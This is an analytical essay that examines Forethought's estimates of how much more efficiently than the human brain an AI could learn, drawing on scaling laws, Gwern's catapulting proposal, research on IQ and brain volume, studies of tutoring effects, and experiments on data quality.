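The same difficulty arises when we compare the saving with the rest of the estimate. If better proportions could produce an expert for 4.5 OOMs less than 1e24 FLOP, training would take about 3e19 FLOP. Forethought assumes that training ASARA takes 1e28 FLOP, which is 8.5 OOMs more. AI developers already give their networks at least as much data as the Chinchilla rule recommends, so today's learning algorithms would have to be about 300 million times less efficient than the brain's for reasons unrelated to the balance between network size and data. That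 is possible, but hard to reconcile with other entries on the list, several of which assume that the brain's algorithm is worse than what a machine could use.

Forethought accepts that the brain might have a completely different optimal ratio, but argues that short lives are a hard biological constraint, so it is very plausible that the brain is significantly undertrained whatever its scaling law. This argument requires only that people would have kept learning useful things if they had lived and stayed able to learn for longer. Other animals offer some support. Gwern points out that among primates, whales, elephants and birds, intelligence tends to go with long childhoods and long lives, as one would expect if large brains need a lot of experience.

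But Gwern also asks why people seem to learn much less after young adulthood, even though many still function well. If lack of time were the only limit, people should keep learning at full speed into old age. Perhaps we evolved to learn less with age because few of our ancestors lived long enough to benefit from further learning, in which case an artificial brain might not decline in the same way. Or perhaps a mature brain has less to gain from more data than the scaling law implies. The reply makes some gain likely but doesn't establish whether it would be tenfold or ten-thousandfold.

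There is no separate calculation for the low end of the range, 10 times. With the refitted constants, a gain of 10 times corresponds to roughly 1e13 data points in a lifetime, or 10,000 per second. Since no one knows much about the right unit or the right law, a gain below 10 times is also quite possible.

### Experiments with little data and ample computation

Until recently, text was plentiful and computation was expensive, so researchers had little reason to study networks that are too large for their data. That is changing, because the computation used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year while the amount of text on the web grows by only 3% a year, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). The paper therefore examines how well a network can learn from a fixed amount of text with unlimited computation, which is close to the situation that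 the argument ascribes to the brain.

The simplest way to use more computation on the same text is to train on it repeatedly. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites an earlier study in which up to four passes were almost as good as the same amount of new text, but the benefit of more computation faded quickly after that. This could apply to people too, since the brain replays memories and children happily watch one video hundreds of times. Because of this repetition, a lifetime of 1e9 seconds contains fewer than 1e9 different experiences.

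Kim and colleagues trained networks on 200 million tokens of web text, starting with the standard approach of repeating the data and enlarging the network. Both steps helped at first but then made the results worse. After enough passes through the data, a network with 300 million parameters began to overfit, fitting its training text ever more closely while its predictions on new text got worse. Larger networks soon overfit too. Even with the best number of passes for each size, the network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million.

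The remedy was much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that pulls a network's parameters towards zero during training and so makes it harder to memorise the data. For the largest networks, the best setting was about 30 times the usual one. Once the team had tuned this together with the number of passes and the learning rate, loss fell steadily with size. The four networks they trained fit the curve

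L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. The largest of them had 140 times more parameters per token than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

So an oversized network need not do worse than a smaller one. But the extra size helps little, because at 1.4 billion parameters the loss is already within 0.04 of the curve's floor of 3.43. If we count one data point per second, the brain has about 14,000 times as many synapses per data point as this network had parameters per token. Making the network 14,000 times larger would take 14,000 times the computation and lower the loss by less than 0.04. This is quite good evidence for the core of the undertrained-brain argument, because it comes from training designed for scarce data and does not use the Chinchilla constants, though it extrapolates far from four small networks.

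The team found that ensembles, groups of networks trained separately on the same text and then averaged in their predictions, made better use of the computation. An ensemble of three networks with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single network of any size. That limit fell from 3.43 for a single network to 3.34 for an ensemble with unlimited members, and to 3.27 after the team retuned the training for ensembles. The retuned training makes each member overfit more than would be good for a network used alone, which may help because different members then pick up different features of the text.

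An ensemble with more and larger networks gave the best result. The standard approach would need 5.17 times as much data to match it, even with unlimited computation. Projections suggest that the advantage persists with more data. Most of the advantage also doesn't require running a huge system after training, since a single network of 300 million parameters, trained to imitate eight others, kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit. In a separate test on mathematical text, an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens beat ordinary training on all 73 billion.

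A brain's spare synapses may work partly like an ensemble, with many circuits learning the same thing in different ways. If so, the brain wastes less than a single oversized network would. But a gain equivalent to about five times more data, or even seventeen, would not come close to making up for a 2-million-fold shortage.

These experiments also bear on how much of the multiplier an AI could gain. A network as large as the brain would need 2e15 tokens to satisfy the Chinchilla rule, at least several times more than frontier models train on now, and about 1.2e30 FLOP, or 120 times what Forethought assumes for ASARA. Hardware is roughly fixed in a software intelligence explosion, so the gain would have to come from training smaller networks on more data. Kim and colleagues note that some developers already train on 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times the Chinchilla ratio, because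 small networks are cheaper to run. AI therefore already trains for longer than a human lifetime. The multiplier measures an advantage AI would still have if it matched the brain in every other respect, and obtaining it requires no new discovery.

The ideal ratio of training data to parameters may depend on the quality of the data. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a 2024 finding that networks trained on higher-quality text do best with fewer tokens per parameter. If human experience is high-quality data in the same sense, the brain is less oversized than it seems, and the gain from training longer overlaps with the gain from better data.

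### Gwern's case for oversized networks

All of these calculations treat a network that is too large for its data as inefficient. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, which Gwern drafted in 2024 and made public in 2026, suggests that this imbalance could be why people understand things as well as they do. On this view, current language models reach a low loss in the easiest way, by memorising many facts and statistical shortcuts that work on familiar problems but fail on unusual ones. The brain has far more capacity than data, forgets most of what it sees, and is pushed towards simpler rules that apply more widely.

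The idea builds on an effect called grokking. In the original experiment, researchers trained a small network on arithmetic problems. It soon memorised the training problems perfectly but failed almost completely on new ones. After much more training, it sometimes began to solve the new ones too, because it had moved from a table of memorised answers to something like a general procedure. Strong weight decay made this more likely. Gwern proposes to cause the same change in language models by training an extremely large network on a small, very varied set of texts, with a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls. The high rates are meant to throw the network out of a memorised solution, hence "catapulting", and the low rates let it settle into a better one.

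A human-sized version would have more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly more than 100 trillion, and would train on around 100 million words, both close to the numbers for a person.

The proposal would explain several things that the Chinchilla formula does not. People forget nearly everything they read, while language models can often reproduce a page after seeing it once. People are also hard to fool with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake, but neural networks have been vulnerable to them for more than a decade. Gwern cites theoretical work suggesting that robust image classifiers would need at least 100 times more parameters than current ones.

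If this is right, the comparison in the worked example is misleading. Loss is an average over mostly easy predictions, so the network of 290 million parameters would have the same average loss as the brain-sized one without having learned the same things. Shrinking the brain to save computation would then remove the ability that made it worth imitating, and most of the downward saving of 4.5 OOMs would not be real. A longer life could still help by giving a brain of the same size more experience, but the gain would be smaller, nearer to the 2.3 OOMs from extending the lifespan alone, and perhaps less if extra data encourages memorising.

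Gwern rates his own idea "unlikely", and the evidence so far is thin. Grokking can take hours even in tiny networks on toy problems. Kim and colleagues got more from scarce data by using large networks, many passes and heavy regularisation, which agrees with part of the proposal. But their loss fell smoothly with size and soon flattened out, with no sign of a sudden shift to a better solution. However, they measured average loss and a few easy benchmarks, and Gwern expects the benefits to appear first on hard or unusual problems that barely affect such measures.

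This also makes the proposal difficult to refute. It predicts that a catapulted network will look worse than an ordinary one for most of its training, so a researcher whose run disappoints cannot easily tell whether the idea is wrong or the run was too short. Gwern suggests a test that avoids some of this difficulty. Researchers would train small networks on arithmetic, set aside the hardest 0.1% of problems, and check whether errors on those fall faster with scale under the new method than under the usual one. They could then look inside the network for a working arithmetic procedure. There is almost no evidence at the scale that matters for the brain. Gwern found essentially no research on training language models with more than 10 trillion parameters, and the largest network in Kim's team's 200-million-token experiments had 1.4 billion.

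## Larger networks than the brain and the spread of human ability

If a large brain helps people to learn from little experience, an AI could do better with a larger network, since it need not fit inside a skull. Forethought's list has no entry for larger networks. The nearest entry, worth 3 to 10 times, is for variation between humans. It starts from the fact that some people learn much better than others with brains of similar size, which suggests that the same computation could achieve more. That would be a software gain, while the benefit of a larger network would not, because a larger network uses more computation. However, the evidence for the software gain comes partly from studies of brain size.

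### From IQ points to computation

Forethought suggests that combining the best mutations and making more changes of the same kind might raise human intelligence by more than 100 IQ points. At its rate of 30 points per doubling of lifetime computation, a 100-point gain would let a brain learn as well as an ordinary brain with ten times the computation. This counts as headroom because it is an improvement on the ordinary brain.

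The result depends heavily on the rate. Thirty points per doubling is about 100 points for every factor of ten. A forum essay, *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, estimates about 50, with a plausible range of 25 to 100. On IQ tests, the share of people who answer a typical question correctly rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. On a typical AI benchmark, models' scores rise from 10% to 90% as effective compute grows about tenfold. If the two increases are equivalent, a factor of ten in effective compute corresponds to 50 IQ points.

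The essay also cites TrackingAI, a project that gives IQ tests to AI models. On questions meant to be absent from the training data, scores rose by 15 to 20 points a year, while effective compute grew about tenfold a year. The essay treats this gain as a lower bound, because AI abilities are uneven and a model's weak areas lower its total score.

| Source of the rate | IQ points per factor of ten | Multiplier for 45 points | Multiplier for 100 points |
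|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | 100 | 2.8 | 10 |
| Forum essay, central guess | 50 | 8 | 100 |
| Forum essay, low end | 25 | 63 | 10,000 |
| TrackingAI scores | 15 to 20 | 180 to 1,000 | 100,000 to 4.6 million |

The less a given amount of computation adds to intelligence, the larger the multiplier. Someone who thinks extra computation adds little should therefore put this entry far above 10 times. But the additional OOMs would not make the resulting AI any smarter, because every figure in the last column expresses the same guess of 100 points in another unit.

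One reader of the forum essay objected that developers make benchmarks hard enough that models won't pass them too soon. How quickly models' scores rise may then reflect test design more than how intelligence grows with computation. This is a good reason to distrust the central guess of 50, but it doesn't support Forethought's 100.

### IQ points beyond the observed range

An IQ score is a rank converted into a number. On the usual scale, the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15 points, so a person who scores 130 did better than about 98% of people. If scores follow a normal distribution, about one person in 76 billion would score 200 or higher, which is at least 6.7 standard deviations above the average. Because 76 billion is more than nine times the number of people alive, no test-maker could find enough such people to calibrate the scale. According to the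 forum essay, the good data end at about 145.

Test-makers can also define the scale using item response theory, which places people and questions on one line. The chance of a correct answer rises along an S-shaped curve as a person's ability increases relative to the question's difficulty. In principle, test-makers could extend this line by writing questions that only machines can answer. The two scales agree closely between about 70 and 145. This suggests that IQ points measure something fairly regular within that range, but we can't infer from it how much computation another 50 or 100 points would take.

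By Forethought's rule, the low end of its range, a threefold gain over an average learner, requires 48 more IQ points, for an IQ of about 148. Some people have IQs that high, so a gain of this size is reasonably well grounded if the rule is right. The high end requires another 52 points, and there is no human example of that.

The starting point also matters, because Forethought compares ASARA with a human expert, and experts in AI research are presumably well above average. For an expert with an IQ of 130, the data extend only 15 points higher, which is half a doubling, or a factor of 1.4, so even the low end of 3 is an extrapolation.

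### Brain volume and intelligence

*Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022) notes that a noticeable improvement in machine learning usually takes several times more parameters or data. Human brains differ in size by less than a factor of two, yet some people advance science while others struggle with simple problems. By Forethought's rule, people with IQs of 55 and 145 differ by a factor of 8 in effective computation, so most of the difference must come from something other than brain size.

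Measurements support this. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 86 brain-scan studies of more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in volume therefore account for about 6% of the variance in IQ. The most extreme ways of analysing the data gave correlations of 0.10 and 0.37. The first brain-scan study had reported 0.51, but most later ones found much weaker correlations. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* cites a correlation of 0.276 among 18,426 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study.

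A weak correlation between brain size and IQ can still mean a large effect per doubling, because brain size varies so little between people. A person whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average scores 0.24 × 15 = 3.6 IQ points higher on average. Suppose one standard deviation is a tenth of the average volume. Doubling the average volume then adds ten standard deviations, which gives 36 points if the relationship is linear, or 26 points if equal percentage increases in volume have equal effects.

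Forethought's 30 points per doubling falls between the two. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because nobody has a brain ten standard deviations larger than average, and the lowest and highest correlations, 0.10 and 0.37, give estimates of 11 and 56 points. Some of the correlation may also come from factors such as good health, which could improve both brain size and test scores. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* points out that men's and women's brains differ substantially in size while their average intelligence differs little or not at all. Other features probably compensate for size, so volume alone is a poor guide to how much computation a brain does.

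Comparing humans with chimpanzees covers a wider range of brain sizes. An average human skull would hold three pints and a chimpanzee's less than one, according to Scientific American's *Don't Brag about Your Large Brain, Pres. Trump*. At 30 IQ points per doubling in size, a threefold difference is worth 48 points. No IQ test covers both species, and opinions on the real gap differ widely. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern considers the gap small for such a difference in size, since chimpanzees often seem competitive with some humans in intelligence and ingenuity.

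Yudkowsky puts more weight on design. In *New report*, his announcement of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he writes that better software probably accounts for most of the difference between modern humans and Australopithecus, an extinct relative whose brain was not much larger than a chimpanzee's. Culture also complicates the comparison. Scientific American reports that human brains have shrunk over the past 30,000 years, a period in which people invented farming, writing and science. Much of what a modern adult can do and a chimpanzee cannot comes from other people's discoveries, so comparing the two species cannot show how much ability comes from brain size.

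### Combining favourable genes

*Scaling laws vs individual differences* considers several reasons why people with similar brains differ so much in ability. Small improvements in prediction may make many more tasks solvable. People may also exaggerate the differences, because they build tests around tasks that some people can do and others can't. In either case, the gap between an average and a brilliant mind could correspond to a modest difference in computation. Some brains may also be wired in ways that make them learn better than others of the same size.

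The remaining explanation, which matters most for Forethought's 100 points, is that everyone inherits many slightly harmful mutations, and people with fewer of them may be more intelligent. The essay's guess is that the mutations make signals in the brain noisier, which would do most damage to long chains of reasoning. If this is right, selecting embryos for intelligence over many generations would bring smaller and smaller gains as it approached a ceiling, which is the intelligence of a normal-sized brain with no harmful mutations.

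A simple model estimates how much higher IQ could be without harmful genetic variants. Suppose that people carry 100 such variants on average, that each lowers IQ by the same amount, and that people inherit them independently. The number then varies between people with a standard deviation of about √100 = 10 variants, so someone with none would be 10 genetic standard deviations above the average. If genes account for half the variance in IQ, one genetic standard deviation is 15 × √0.5 = 10.6 points, and the gain is 106 points. If people carried 25 variants on average, the gain would be 53 points, and with an average of 1,000 it would be 335.

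Forethought's 100 points is therefore the gain we would expect from removing about 90 equally harmful variants. In the online discussion of *Scaling laws vs individual differences*, one commenter describes intelligence as highly polygenic (dependent on a great many genes), so the number of variants could well be higher. However, the model just adds up their effects. That may be a good approximation among living people, who are mostly within three or four standard deviations of the average, but it could fail long before ten standard deviations. For example, two mutations might impair the same process, so that repairing the second brings little once the first is gone.

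The blog Slate Star Codex discusses a more general objection. Breaking a random part often makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. Differences in human ability may likewise reflect how much damage people carry from mutations, and so offer little guidance on how to improve an undamaged brain. The blog suggests that mutations don't explain everything, because the gap between a mouse and an average person would remain immense. Still, an undamaged human brain is a possible learner, so if it could really score 100 points above an ordinary brain, the effective limits must be at least that high, whether or not an AI reaches them in the same way.

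Some of the variation in ability may come from more relevant practice, which Forethought counts under a different entry, rather than from the learning algorithm. Another commenter on *Scaling laws vs individual differences* argued that genes also influence what people enjoy thinking about. A child who spends every free moment rotating shapes in their head will get very good at it. The essay's author replied that general aptitude is at least partly independent of interests. Both can be true, but the multiplier should include only the variation that remains among people with similar practice.

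### How much data a larger network can save

Networks with more parameters usually learn more from each example. One explanation is that a larger network has more possible patterns available at once, so each example is more likely to strengthen a useful one. The Chinchilla formula implies a limit to this effect, though it does not explain it.

Take a network trained in the compute-optimal way, with a size penalty a = A/N^α and a data penalty b = B/D^β. Its loss is E + a + b. At the optimum αa = βb, so a = (β/α)b. Now make the network infinitely large, so that its size penalty falls to zero. To end up with the same loss, it can have a data penalty of a + b instead of b, which means it can train on less data. Since the data penalty is proportional to 1/D^β, the amount of data falls by a factor of

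((a + b)/b)^(1/β) = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

This is 2.05^2.73, or 7.1, with the refitted constants and 1.82^3.57, or 8.5, with the published ones. So a network of any size needs at least about a ninth to a seventh of the original data.

For a network k times larger, the size penalty falls to a/k^α instead of zero. The same steps give the saving at any size, and the training computation is approximately C = 6ND. The table uses the refitted constants.

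| Network size compared with the optimum | Data needed falls by a factor of | Training computation rises by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 10 times | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| 20 times | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 100 times | 5.3 | 19 |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 | 160 |
| Infinite | 7.1 | Infinite |

Doubling the network is useful to a developer who is short of data, because it reduces the data needed by more than 40% and requires only 15% more computation. Going from 100 to 1,000 times the optimal size saves little more data and requires over eight times as much computation. At every size in the table, the network is more sample-efficient than the optimal one but less training-efficient. When the supply of hardware is fixed, making networks larger is one way to use the available computation, and it does not count as a software improvement.

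The Dwarkesh Podcast uses the limit to respond to the suggestion that AI will learn as efficiently as people once its networks are as large as the brain. It puts current frontier models at roughly 5 trillion parameters and the brain at 100 trillion synapses. By the formula, a 20-fold increase in size would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 4, far less than the human advantage, which the podcast puts at a factor of thousands to millions.

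According to the podcast, different constants would not change the nature of the result. The saving does stay finite, but its size is very sensitive to the exponents. If the two exponents are equal, the formula simplifies to 2^(1/β), which is 32 for exponents of 0.2, about 1,000 for 0.1 and about a million for 0.05. Size alone could explain the whole human advantage only if the exponents were about 0.05 to 0.1, well below the 0.28 to 0.37 in the two fits. The argument therefore holds for networks that follow something like the Chinchilla law, but nobody has measured these exponents for brains.

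No one has tested the formula on extremely large networks either. Gwern asks how large a network can become before it stops getting more sample-efficient, and whether better regularisation could then help. Kim and colleagues found gains from stronger weight decay and ensembles, which suggests that better training can help. So the limit of 7 to 9 applies only to increasing size with a fixed training method, and better methods may exceed it.

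### Too large for its data, or not large enough

The largest entry on Forethought's list depends on the assumption that the brain has far too many synapses for a lifetime of experience. That seems to contradict the idea that AI would benefit from a network larger than the brain. Under the refitted formula, with one data point per second, an infinitely large brain would need 1.7% less experience than a real one to reach the same loss. If the formula is right, an AI with no more experience than a person would gain almost nothing from a larger network.

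But the formula then fits badly with the evidence on brain volume. Doubling the number of synapses would lower the loss by about 0.0014, whereas the correlation between brain volume and IQ suggested a gain of around 30 points. Perhaps tiny differences in loss make a large difference to ability, as *Scaling laws vs individual differences* proposes. Otherwise, either the correlation overstates the effect of size or the brain is much less oversized than the formula implies. If the brain is less oversized, the multiplier for too little data, the largest on the list, is too high. Evidence that larger brains are smarter thus supports the rule of 30 points per doubling but casts doubt on that multiplier.

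There is also evidence that brains have spare capacity. Gwern notes that they can survive losing much of their tissue, even a whole hemisphere, if the loss happens early enough in development, and that injuries that lower overall IQ are surprisingly hard to find. The spare capacity may still help a large brain learn faster from scarce experience, even if it could manage with much less tissue.

The two claims are compatible if one is about using computation efficiently and the other is about using data efficiently. An animal with a short life has little experience to learn from, so a brain that wastes computation may still be the best way to learn from it. A developer with little data and plenty of chips is in the same position. Both would be using networks too large to make the best use of computation, but they would be right to do so because data is what they lack.

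A larger network also makes sense when there is enough data to train it, but training it on that much data takes an enormous amount of computation. For the 1e28 FLOP that Forethought assumes for ASARA, the refitted formula gives an optimal size of about 11 trillion parameters, roughly a tenth of the brain's synapse count. A developer who built a brain-sized network with that much computation would train it less efficiently but need less data.

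The two gains cannot both apply with a fixed amount of computation, because a larger network leaves less computation for data. If the brain is too large for the computation available to it, an efficient AI should use a smaller network, and being free of the skull's size limit adds nothing to the possible efficiency gain. That could change if better algorithms reduced the computation needed to train each additional parameter. Many language models already activate only part of their network for each token, which reduces the computation that a large total size requires. In that case the saving would come from the algorithm, and an estimate that counted the larger size as a separate gain would count the same saving twice.

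## More relevant, better and better-ordered training data

A larger network learns more from scarce data but needs more computation, while better data can reduce the amount of both data and computation needed. Forethought lists two multipliers for better data, 3 to 10 times for more relevant material and 3 to 300 times for higher-quality material.

### The share of a life spent on relevant learning

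The low estimate for relevance compares 8 hours of study a day with 24 hours of training, where the hours represent shares of computation. The 1e24 FLOP for human lifetime learning covers every hour, asleep or awake. If only 8 hours in 24 help a person become an AI researcher, two-thirds of that computation doesn't contribute. An AI that spent all 1e24 FLOP on relevant material would get three times as much use from it.

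Eight hours a day for 30 years is a high estimate of an expert's study time. Someone who becomes an expert at 30 after ten years of full-time study, at 8 hours a day and 240 days a year, has studied for 19,200 of about 263,000 hours of life. The multiplier would then be about 14, above the top of Forethought's range.

But the other 13 hours probably contributed something. Sleep helps to stabilise new memories, and in recordings from sleeping rats, the hippocampus, a region important for memory, repeats patterns of activity from the preceding day. For the person who studies for 8 hours and sleeps for 8, if sleep serves only the day's studies, 16 hours in 24 are relevant and the multiplier falls from 3 to 1.5. If sleep serves all waking experience equally, half of it counts towards study, so 12 hours are relevant and the multiplier is 2.

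General experience also helps both people and AI. Researchers need language, arithmetic and some sense of what other people will find convincing, and they learn most of this before specialising. In a software intelligence explosion, Forethought expects developers to train models on AI research, on related fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, and on data that teaches general skills such as problem solving. By the strict standard of relevance used to get a multiplier of 14, much of that training would count as irrelevant, just as a person's general experience does. If half of it did, the multiplier would be 7.

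So 3 to 10 is a reasonable range unless sleep and childhood contribute a lot to human learning, in which case it is too high. It also applies only to a specialised AI, since a model that must also discuss poetry has to use some of its training for that.

### Tutoring as a measure of data quality

Forethought bases its entry for data quality on the observation that people learn much more efficiently from material organised by an outstanding communicator. It adds that AI could assemble even better data, including demonstrations of superhuman performance. Research on tutoring, which compares ordinary lessons with teaching fitted to one student, comes closest to measuring such gains in human learners.

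*The 2 Sigma Problem* (Bloom, 1984) reports the most famous result, from experiments by two of Bloom's doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They randomly assigned schoolchildren to an ordinary class of about 30, a similar class with extra tests and corrections (called mastery learning), or a tutor. After 11 lessons over three weeks, the average tutored child scored about two standard deviations, or two sigma, above the ordinary class's average, which is higher than 98% of that class. The average child in the mastery learning class scored about one standard deviation above it.

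Tutoring produced only part of the effect. Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* says the tutored children also took second quizzes after correction, got about an hour more teaching a week, and had specially trained instructors. It attributes about half of the effect to the testing and feedback. The final test covered only probability or map-making, which the researchers had chosen because the children knew nothing about them, and large effects are easier to produce when students start from zero. Bloom reported that children spent 65% of lesson time on task in the ordinary class and over 90% with a tutor. Tutored children therefore did about 1.4 times as much active learning per lesson, a gain that Forethought would count under relevance.

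Later reviews found much smaller effects. A 1982 review of 65 tutoring studies, cited by Education Next, found an average effect of 0.33 standard deviations. The average was 0.84 on narrow tests written by the researchers but 0.27 on broader standardised tests. A 2020 review of 96 randomised studies found an average of 0.37, and none of the studies found an effect as large as two standard deviations. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) analysed 282 randomised trials. In the trials most like large American programmes that aim to raise standardised test scores, effects were a third to a half as large as in the full set.

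VanLehn (2011) tested the common belief that teaching works better when the teacher interacts more closely with the student. The University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* reports that, in his review, human tutors raised scores by 0.79 standard deviations, software that responds to each step of a student's work by 0.76, and software that responds only to the final answer by 0.31. The benefit of closer interaction therefore levelled off once the software followed each step. A later review of 50 evaluations of tutoring software, *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016), found a median gain of 0.66 standard deviations, though results again depended heavily on whether the test was local or standardised.

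Recent trials of AI tutors fit this pattern. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) gave 2,383 people an hour with an AI tutor, an hour with a human tutor or an hour of unrelated videos, and tested them before and after on questions like those in the GRE, an exam for entry to graduate school. AI tutoring raised scores by 6.15 percentage points more than the videos did, or about 0.38 standard deviations. AI and human tutoring were statistically equivalent across the whole exam, but the results for the verbal section alone were not enough to establish equivalence. Students gained about as much from Gemini 3.5 Flash as from GPT-5.5 Pro, a stronger model whose sessions cost 20 times as much. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, reports a smaller trial with 165 British pupils. Pupils guided by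 the AI solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those with human tutors alone.

### From standard deviations to computation

These effect sizes are measured in standard deviations, which describe how much students differ from one another on a particular test, so none of them is a compute multiplier. The same few extra correct answers make a larger effect in a uniform class than in a mixed one. A compute multiplier measures how much less computation a learner needs to reach the same level. A brain runs at much the same rate however well someone teaches it, so the human equivalent of computation is time. We need to know how many hours of ordinary teaching would match one hour of the better kind.

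If a year of better teaching adds d standard deviations to normal progress of s standard deviations, students learn 1 + d/s times as fast. According to Education Next, two standard deviations represent more than a year's learning in the first years of school and about five years' learning in middle and high school, so young children normally progress by almost 2 standard deviations a year and teenagers by about 0.4.

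| Added by a year of better teaching (standard deviations) | Speed-up for young children | Speed-up for teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (more than most educational interventions achieve) | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| 0.37 (average for tutoring in the 2020 review) | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 2 (Bloom's claim) | 2 | 6 |

The same effect can thus mean a small or a large speed-up, depending on the students' age. The length of the teaching matters just as much. If tutoring added 0.37 for teenagers in a fifth of a year, the speed-up would be 5.6 instead of 1.9. But many programmes provide tutoring on top of normal lessons, so part of the effect comes from more teaching rather than better teaching.

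Dividing Bloom's gain of two standard deviations by teenagers' normal three-week progress of about 0.023 standard deviations greatly overstates how much faster the students learned. It suggests they learned almost 90 times as fast, but the 0.023 comes from broad tests of everything learned over many years, while Bloom's two comes from a narrow test of a new topic. The children in the ordinary class also learned a great deal in three weeks, as measured by the narrow test.

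Contractor and Reyes (2026) avoid some of these problems in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* by holding study time fixed. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, with or without AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the control group scored 56.3% and students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher, a gain of 0.28 standard deviations. A week later the gain was 0.21 standard deviations, though it had faded for students who had the AI write the essay for them. If we assume that students would have scored 30% without studying, then studying added 26.3 points without AI and 33.5 with it, or about 1.3 times as much in the same time. The results of *StudentBench* can't be converted this way because its control group did not study at all during the hour.

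On most of these readings, good teaching makes people learn 1.2 to 2 times as fast. A threefold gain is possible but would be unusual, and nothing in the tutoring research comes near a 300-fold gain. Students' limits may explain this as much as the limits of teaching do. People can read only so fast and concentrate only so much, so an AI might benefit more from excellent material than a pupil does from an excellent tutor.

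### Filtering and rewriting text for language models

For AI, researchers can measure the gain directly by training the same network on different data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on the Dwarkesh Podcast's website, did this for 2019 to 2025. For each year, the team chose one public method for building and training a language model and one public collection of text. It then trained networks on combinations of these methods and collections, using up to 1e19 FLOP, and scored them on ten sets of fairly easy questions.

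The older version used the GPT-2 method with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newer version used the OLMo-2 method with UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection from the whole web, filtered with a program that predicts which text will improve a model's performance. The team calculated how much less computation the newer version needed to match the older one's score. At 1e19 FLOP, better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0 and better methods by a factor of 3.7.

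These savings can't simply be multiplied. Their product is about 44 times, but the team measured a combined gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. The scores themselves were nearly additive, since the separate effects of data and method explained 88% of the variation between networks.

The factor of 12 may not hold for larger models either. Mediocre text takes up capacity that a small network needs for better text, but a large network has room for both. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so developers have to repeat it more often, especially because frontier models train on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. The experiment didn't cover synthetic data (text written by AI) or data written by experts, which may add to the gain.

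The Pile, a newer collection that included medical papers, computer code, patents and parliamentary debates, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because the test consisted mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Less of the Pile was relevant to that test, though it is not a worse collection in general. Part of the measured gain from "quality" is therefore a gain from relevance, which Forethought lists separately.

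Another way to improve data is to have a strong model produce training examples for a weaker one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training computation. This roughly thirtyfold saving leaves out the computation that trained the teacher. It is also purely a downward gain, because distillation reproduces existing capabilities with less computation but doesn't let a developer reach higher ones with the largest amount of computation anyone has used. It is therefore little evidence about Forethought's headroom.

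The factor of 12 also measures progress from a crude sample of the web, whereas human students already learn from textbooks and teachers, which are much better. Most of this progress helps AI catch up with the quality of human education. In Forethought's estimate, it belongs to the 2 to 6 OOMs between ASARA and human learning, not to the multipliers beyond the brain.

### The order of the material

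A good course also presents its material in a sensible order. Forethought has no separate multiplier for this, so any gain must be counted within the 3 to 300. Order can matter a lot for people. Bloom describes a study by another of his students, Leyton, in which teachers of second-year algebra and French spent 3 to 4 hours of the first week reteaching the prerequisites their pupils lacked. Other classes spent the time on a general review. After two weeks, the classes that had relearned the prerequisites scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher on the new material.

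Language models have gained much less from training on easy examples before hard ones. In the 2023 BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train models on at most 100 million words, many entrants tried some kind of curriculum. Most of these curricula did not help, and a few helped modestly. One plausible reason is that a network trains on so many examples in random order that it can learn simple patterns early and still get plenty of difficult examples later, whereas a pupil who lacks the prerequisites for a lesson gets little from it and may not hear it again.

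Ordering by quality seems to work better. Developers often train on broad web text first and then switch to a smaller amount of carefully chosen material, a stage known as mid-training. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) lists learning how to do mid-training as one of the few algorithmic changes of recent years with a massive impact, but adds that it depends vitally on the data. The benefit of putting the best data last is hard to separate from the benefit of having that data at all.

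### Data's share of measured software progress

Millidge argues that better data has improved AI software far more than most other changes have. Epoch AI finds this plausible because the networks themselves have changed so little. Its best guess is that the computation needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but their designs are too similar to account for that difference. In the experiment on data and methods, data contributed 1.08 orders of magnitude and methods 0.57, so about two-thirds of the gain came from data.

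*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) instead attributes 72% of the gain (in orders of magnitude) at the scale of 2023 training to replacing LSTMs, an older type of network, with transformers. It attributes most of the rest to the Chinchilla balance between network size and data. Both changes help more in larger training runs. According to Epoch AI, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3e16 FLOP. Extending the trend to 1e23 FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000, but the experiments stopped at 1e18 FLOP.

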